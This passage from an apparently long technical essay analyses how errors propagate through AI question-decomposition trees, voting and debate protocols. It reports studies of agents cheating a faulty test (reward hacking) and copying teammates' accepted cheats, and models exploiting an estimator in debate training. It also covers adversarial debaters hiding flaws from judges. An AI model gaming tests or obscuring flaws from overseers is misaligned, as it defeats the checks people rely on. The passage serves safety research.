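A requirement based on K is only as accurate as the estimate of K. Suppose a tester plants errors at 1,000 randomly chosen nodes across many runs of the 1,365-node tree, and 50 of them make the root wrong. The estimate of K is then 68, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50 to 90. If the tester plants only 100 errors and none makes the root wrong, K could still be as high as 41, in which case 90% reliability would require an error rate below about 0.25%.

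K also changes with the error rate, because influence depends on how probable each input value is (*Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics*, 2018). For independent errors in a tree where a further error never helps, the *Margulis-Russo formula* relates the two exactly. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) gives the formula, in which the rate of change of an event's probability equals the total influence at that point. So when the error rate at every node rises slightly, the root's failure rate rises K times as much.

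In the bridge tree, K is 1 when errors are very rare, because only the load limit matters. It rises to 1.35 at an error rate of 5% and to 1.9 at 20%, because errors more often coincide with a second error that removes their backup. The verdict's failure rate is the error rate times the average of K over all error rates from zero to that rate. At 5%, that average is 1.18, which gives the 5.9% failure rate. Planting single errors in otherwise perfect runs misses this increase, because it always gives a K of 1.

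In an all-or-nothing tree, K instead falls as the error rate rises. With 1,365 essential nodes, it drops from 1,365 to about 350 at an error rate of 0.1%, because most errors then occur in runs that another error has already spoiled. K is therefore a good guide only in trees whose root answer is usually right.

Repair can also weaken as errors become more common. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. This is partly because some runs are harder than others throughout. But if errors also cause further errors, a lower error rate both leaves fewer errors to repair and makes the steps that repair them more reliable.

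An average K can also hide large differences between questions. Suppose every node is essential in 5% of questions and no node is essential in the rest. The average K is 68, so a designer who wants 90% reliability would accept an error rate of 0.15% per node. The tree would then fail on only 4.4% of all questions, which is better than required, but it would fail on 87% of the questions where every node is essential.

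Multiplying the average accuracies of the steps doesn't reveal whether errors cluster on the same hard cases. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of how finely to split value-added tax decisions, notes that a pipeline's accuracy can exceed this product when errors cluster this way. A designer may take the surplus as a sign that the system tolerates errors, but it comes from easy cases, where the steps made few errors.

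It is safer to estimate K separately for each kind of question, and to separate questions whose true answer is yes from those whose true answer is no. Tunctürk and colleagues do something similar by calculating a failure rate for each kind of input and weighting it by how often that kind occurs in use. A change in these weights alone can raise the overall failure rate. If the fragile questions grow from 5% to 20% of the total, it rises from 4.4% to 17%.

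## Random, shared and deliberately placed errors

The effective number of essential nodes, K, is an average over the places where errors fall, so it is a poor guide to deliberately placed errors. An adversary needs only one minimal cut set and will choose the smallest one it can reach. The adversary could be a person who forges documents for the leaves to find, or an AI system that argues for a false conclusion.

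### A tree of majority votes

Suppose a tree has five levels below the root, and every parent takes the majority of three subanswers. The tree has 3^5 = 243 leaves. Suppose also that the correct answer to every subquestion is yes and that the combining steps make no errors. To make the root wrong, an adversary has to make two of its three children wrong, then two of the three children of each of those, and so on down to the leaves. That takes 2^5 = 32 wrong leaves, or 13% of them.

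Now suppose nobody chooses the errors, and each leaf is independently wrong with probability 32/243. An average run then contains 32 errors, as many as the adversary needs. If e is the error rate at one level, a majority at the next level up is wrong when two or three of its inputs are:

e′ = 3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³.

| Level | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Leaves | 1 in 7.6 |
| One level up | 1 in 21 |
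| Two levels up | 1 in 153 |
| Three levels up | 1 in 7,800 |
| Four levels up | 1 in 20 million |
| Root | 1 in 140 trillion |

Thirty-two errors are certain to be fatal if they are deliberately placed on the right leaves, but almost certain to be harmless if they are placed at random. Fewer than one in 10^25 of the ways to pick 32 leaves makes the root wrong.

Extra levels widen the gap. With ten levels, the adversary needs 1,024 of 59,049 leaves, or 1.7%, while random errors become rarer at every level as long as they start below 50%. The weakness comes from layering the votes. If all 243 leaves answered the same question in a single majority vote, the adversary would need 122 errors to overturn it.

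In the tree for closing the town's bridge, the smallest minimal cut set contains only the load limit. Looking up the limit twice more prevents most random failures, but it only raises the number of errors an adversary must place from one to two.

Assigning questions at random can sometimes turn deliberately placed errors into random ones. An adversary who controls 13% of the people answering the leaves can make the root of the majority tree wrong if those people pick their own questions, but almost certainly cannot if the organiser assigns questions at random. This defence fails if the adversary can reach particular leaves in another way, such as through a forged document in the archive.

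### Errors that different models share

Common-cause errors fall between random and deliberately placed ones. Nobody chooses where they occur, but when copies of one model share a gap in knowledge or react the same way to a misleading input, their errors can complete a cut set that independent errors would almost never complete. If one misconception makes every leaf of the majority tree wrong in 1% of runs, the root is wrong in at least 1% of runs. The beta-factor model has a similar lower bound on the failure rate.

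Different models also share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture, which suggests that improving accuracy will not by itself stop models from sharing errors.

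Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlated errors into an effective number of independent votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, this number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

In Kohli's study, nine models from seven developers judged how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this above 1/0.391, or 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. However, Kohli counted every departure from the majority of 100 human annotators as an error, and people disagreed about many of the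 items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

Forecasting errors can be even more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among three models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is loose.

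For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no leaf wrongly 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.39 between the errors of any two. Each pair is then wrong together 2.1% of the time, compared with 0.25% if errors were independent. The majority vote is wrong 2.1% of the time if all joint errors involve all three models, but 6.3% of the time if they always involve exactly two, which is more often than a single model. With independent errors, the majority vote would be wrong 0.7% of the time.

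The correlation between pairs therefore does not determine how well a vote works. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* shows the same problem in real data. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a statistical model fitted to every pair of models, though the 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems. No vote can be right on those problems, because no model gave the right answer.

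Combining models from different families reduces the correlation between their errors but does not necessarily prevent many joint errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs drawn from 15 models on true and false claims. When the researchers read the models' judgements from their internal activations, the average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Both models accepted 8.9% of false claims in cross-family pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another way of reading the activations, cross-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

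These models were wrong fairly often, so many of their joint errors would have occurred even if the errors had been independent. Correlation matters more when errors are rare. For two models that are each wrong 5% of the time, the same drop in correlation would reduce joint errors from 2.0% to 1.5%, which is still six times the rate for independent errors.

Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models label both claims true, they share an error. If both label only the false claim true, the method can't distinguish their shared error from a shared correct answer. It therefore gives a minimum for the number of shared errors but no useful maximum.

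### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that read one another's work can also pick up errors from it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct programs failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat listed as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated as well.

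In networks of 256 agents where no work carried a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents cut the share of cheats after three rounds from 30% to 12%. The result depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

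This kind of spread could undo the benefit of a vote. If three isolated agents each cheat 7% of the time, at least two cheat in 1.4% of cases. If they work in turn and each sees the earlier work listed as accepted, Vaid's rates imply that at least two cheat in about 10% of cases.

Isolated workspaces like Ought's would block most of this. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%.

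Outside an experiment, it is hard to tell whether agents picked up a behavior from other agents or already tended toward it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been unusually receptive. Vaid's experiments with planted records avoid this problem because the agents did not choose what they saw.

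### Reliability and security amplification

Reliability amplification by voting helps when each copy fails rarely and at random. Christiano distinguishes it from *security amplification*, which aims to make it harder to find inputs on which a system reliably fails. Such an input might be a clever argument that would persuade any copy of a person to sabotage the group's work. Voting would not help if every copy saw the argument, because they would all be persuaded.

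The table compares two systems in which a single copy fails on 1% of questions overall.

| Kind of failure | One copy | Vote of three | Vote of nine | Vote of nine, adversary picks the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy fails at random | 1% | 0.03% | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 80 million |
| All copies fail on the same 1% of questions | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100% |

Repetition does not help in the second row, because every copy receives the same input and fails in the same way. Testers cannot distinguish the two systems by asking random questions only once each. For security, Christiano therefore considers the difficulty of finding a bad input more meaningful than the share of random inputs that are bad.

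Christiano's proposed remedy is to split the input instead of repeating it. No copy reads the whole message. Each sees a small piece or an abstract description, such as "a sentence with these parts", and can ask other copies about the parts. To analyse this, Christiano defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability that a person who makes up questions at random would come up with Q. Suppose the simplest question that makes one copy fail has complexity k_A. If the group can break every question into pieces simpler than k_A, no piece can make a copy fail. Any harmful input to the group must then be more complex than k_A, and building groups out of groups raises the bar further.

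A subquestion is simpler than its parent if many parents could have led to it. For example, "When did this happen?" could come from questions about the Great Depression or the Spanish flu. With 16 subquestions per question, each has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent, which means at least 32 equally likely parents could have produced it.

The argument also holds only if the simplest questions are safe and the safe answers combine into safe behaviour. Christiano was fairly confident that a search through 100 million random questions would find none that made a careful person fail, but he did not have the same confidence about a search through 10^30. Splitting also loses abilities that nobody can break into steps, such as a translator's feel for a whole sentence. Christiano later added that this procedure cannot work on its own, though the general approach still seemed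 plausible to him.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Whoever chooses how to split a question can also place an error deliberately. In *AI debate*, two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a human judge. One debater splits the claim into subclaims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed point is simple enough to judge. The judge sees only one path through the tree and relies on the honest debater to make that path lead to a flaw.

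In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported the *obfuscated arguments problem*, a serious difficulty they had encountered when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a large argument for a false answer without either side being able to tell which step was wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with prime numbers. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, split the possible factors into ranges and deny that any range contains one. Both debaters know that at least one denial is false, but finding the false one would mean finding a factor, which is impractical if the number is the product of two large primes.

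When an argument combines its leaves with AND, one wrong leaf is fatal. If only one leaf in 1,024 is wrong, a judge who follows a random path reaches it one time in 1,024, so the argument looks almost identical to a sound one of the same size. The honest debater can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Iterated amplification has a similar problem if a split contains subquestions that the model cannot answer.

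Barnes and Christiano concluded that one might be able to trust only arguments in which random checks would find a flaw. Such an argument has to be small, or robust enough to be wrong only if it has many flaws. The majority tree is robust in this sense, because its root is wrong only if at least 32 of its 243 leaves are wrong. If the root is wrong, checking 21 random leaves finds a wrong leaf with at least 95% probability. In an AND tree with 243 leaves, one wrong leaf is enough to make the root wrong, and reaching the same probability takes 231 checks. Making an adversary corrupt more leaves therefore also makes the corruption easier to find, provided the checker can recognise a wrong leaf.

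### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which the honest side does not have to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, gives his probability for each one, singly and in combination. Alice then picks a subclaim to debate further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. At the last level, a human judges who was right.

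Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true and still claim that the whole argument fails. Alice earns a reward only by showing that one of Bob's probabilities is wrong, and she cannot give much better estimates than his 90%.

But Bob could raise the same doubts about a sound argument with ten true subclaims. Each of his probabilities would be off by only 10 percentage points, yet his verdict on the whole argument would be completely wrong. The protocol therefore needs a condition that rules out such delicate arguments. A split is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, the parent's answer is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors depend on one another.

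| Combining rule | True subanswers | Worst pattern of errors | Smallest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 3 | 3 yes | Two random subanswers | 1.5 |
| Majority of 99 | 66 yes | 17 random yes answers | 3.9 |
| Majority of 99 | 50 yes | One random yes answer | 50 |
| AND of 99 | 99 yes | One random subanswer | 99 |

In the second row, for example, each yes answer is wrong with probability 17/66, and the majority is always wrong, so ρ must be at least 66/17. The last two rows describe arguments that depend on tiny changes in the subclaims.

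The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate of depth d, whatever Bob does. It requires that, for nearly all questions, she can correctly answer every subquestion in her tree and every split the debate might reach is ρ-stable.

Protection against a dishonest Alice needs neither condition. For any strategy she might use, some Bob keeps her average reward to at most

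(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. For q subclaims per split, the bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3q), which is already about a billion for ten subclaims. The theorem also assumes that human judgement at the last level is correct, so it offers no protection against mistakes that the judges share.

An unstable argument loses the debate even if it is correct. Many mathematical proofs are unstable because every step has to hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could send mathematical subclaims to a program that checks formal proofs, and reserve debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

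An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, whereas the corrected version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that introduced the protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive decomposition. Barnes also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

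The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations with a simpler protocol. Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's split is too sensitive. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the combining rule and her claimed subanswers. If Alice's original claim is false, he reaches a false subclaim at the last level with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

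With 99 subclaims per split, three levels and a ρ of 4, the full tree has 970,299 leaves, but Bob succeeds at least one time in 64. In the majority tree, ρ is 1.5 and 1/1.5^5 is 13%, which is exactly the share of leaves an adversary has to corrupt.

Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that uses human judgements only by asking for them needs roughly ρ^d queries. Better debate rules therefore cannot reduce the number of queries needed to check sensitive arguments much below this unless they exploit further structure in how people judge.

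The first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about long texts. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour instead of producing truthful reasoning. Guan and Hou conclude that models may not learn the honest strategy through training, even where it wins in theory.

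The experiment is a weak test of the theorem because such small models probably could not answer every subquestion. It also did not ensure stable splits. Guan and Hou tried to reflect the stability requirement by checking each final subclaim several times and taking the majority, but this makes the leaves more reliable without making the root less sensitive to them.

### Selection without an adversary

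Errors can also concentrate in harmful places without anyone intending it. Suppose a node keeps trying until its answer passes a check that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. An accepted answer is wrong 0.6% of the time if the model gets the question right on 90% of tries, but 83% of the time if it gets it right on only 1%. On harder questions, the model tends to produce more wrong answers before a right one, so a wrong answer is more likely to pass first.

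Repeated checks also change which errors remain. Suppose nine in ten errors are of a kind that a check catches 90% of the time, and the rest are of a kind it catches only 10% of the time. The first round removes 82% of all errors. A second round with the same check removes 50% of the remaining errors, and a third removes only 18% of what is left, because by then nine in ten errors are of the kind it usually misses. The 82% catch rate measured on fresh answers is therefore far too high an estimate for later rounds.

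Training can have a similar effect. Christiano warned in 2016 that strongly optimising for human approval would probably lead to the cases where human judgement is unreasonable. Gorbett and colleagues found a milder version in small classifiers that read a model's activations. When they trained a classifier on both a claim and its opposite, it rarely contradicted itself, so a search for contradictions could detect almost none of its remaining errors.

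A bad enough check can select only errors. In Vaid's experiments, every correct program failed the faulty test, so a system that kept only programs passing all the tests would have been left with those that exploited the tests.

In a decomposition tree, one check often covers many branches, so the errors it misses can survive in all of them. If the check on the town's archive searches accepts any document that mentions the right bridge, both searches may return a record of the wrong repair. The second search then gives little protection, even if the two searchers worked independently. A different kind of check that wasn't used to select the answers would give a fairer estimate of how many errors remain.
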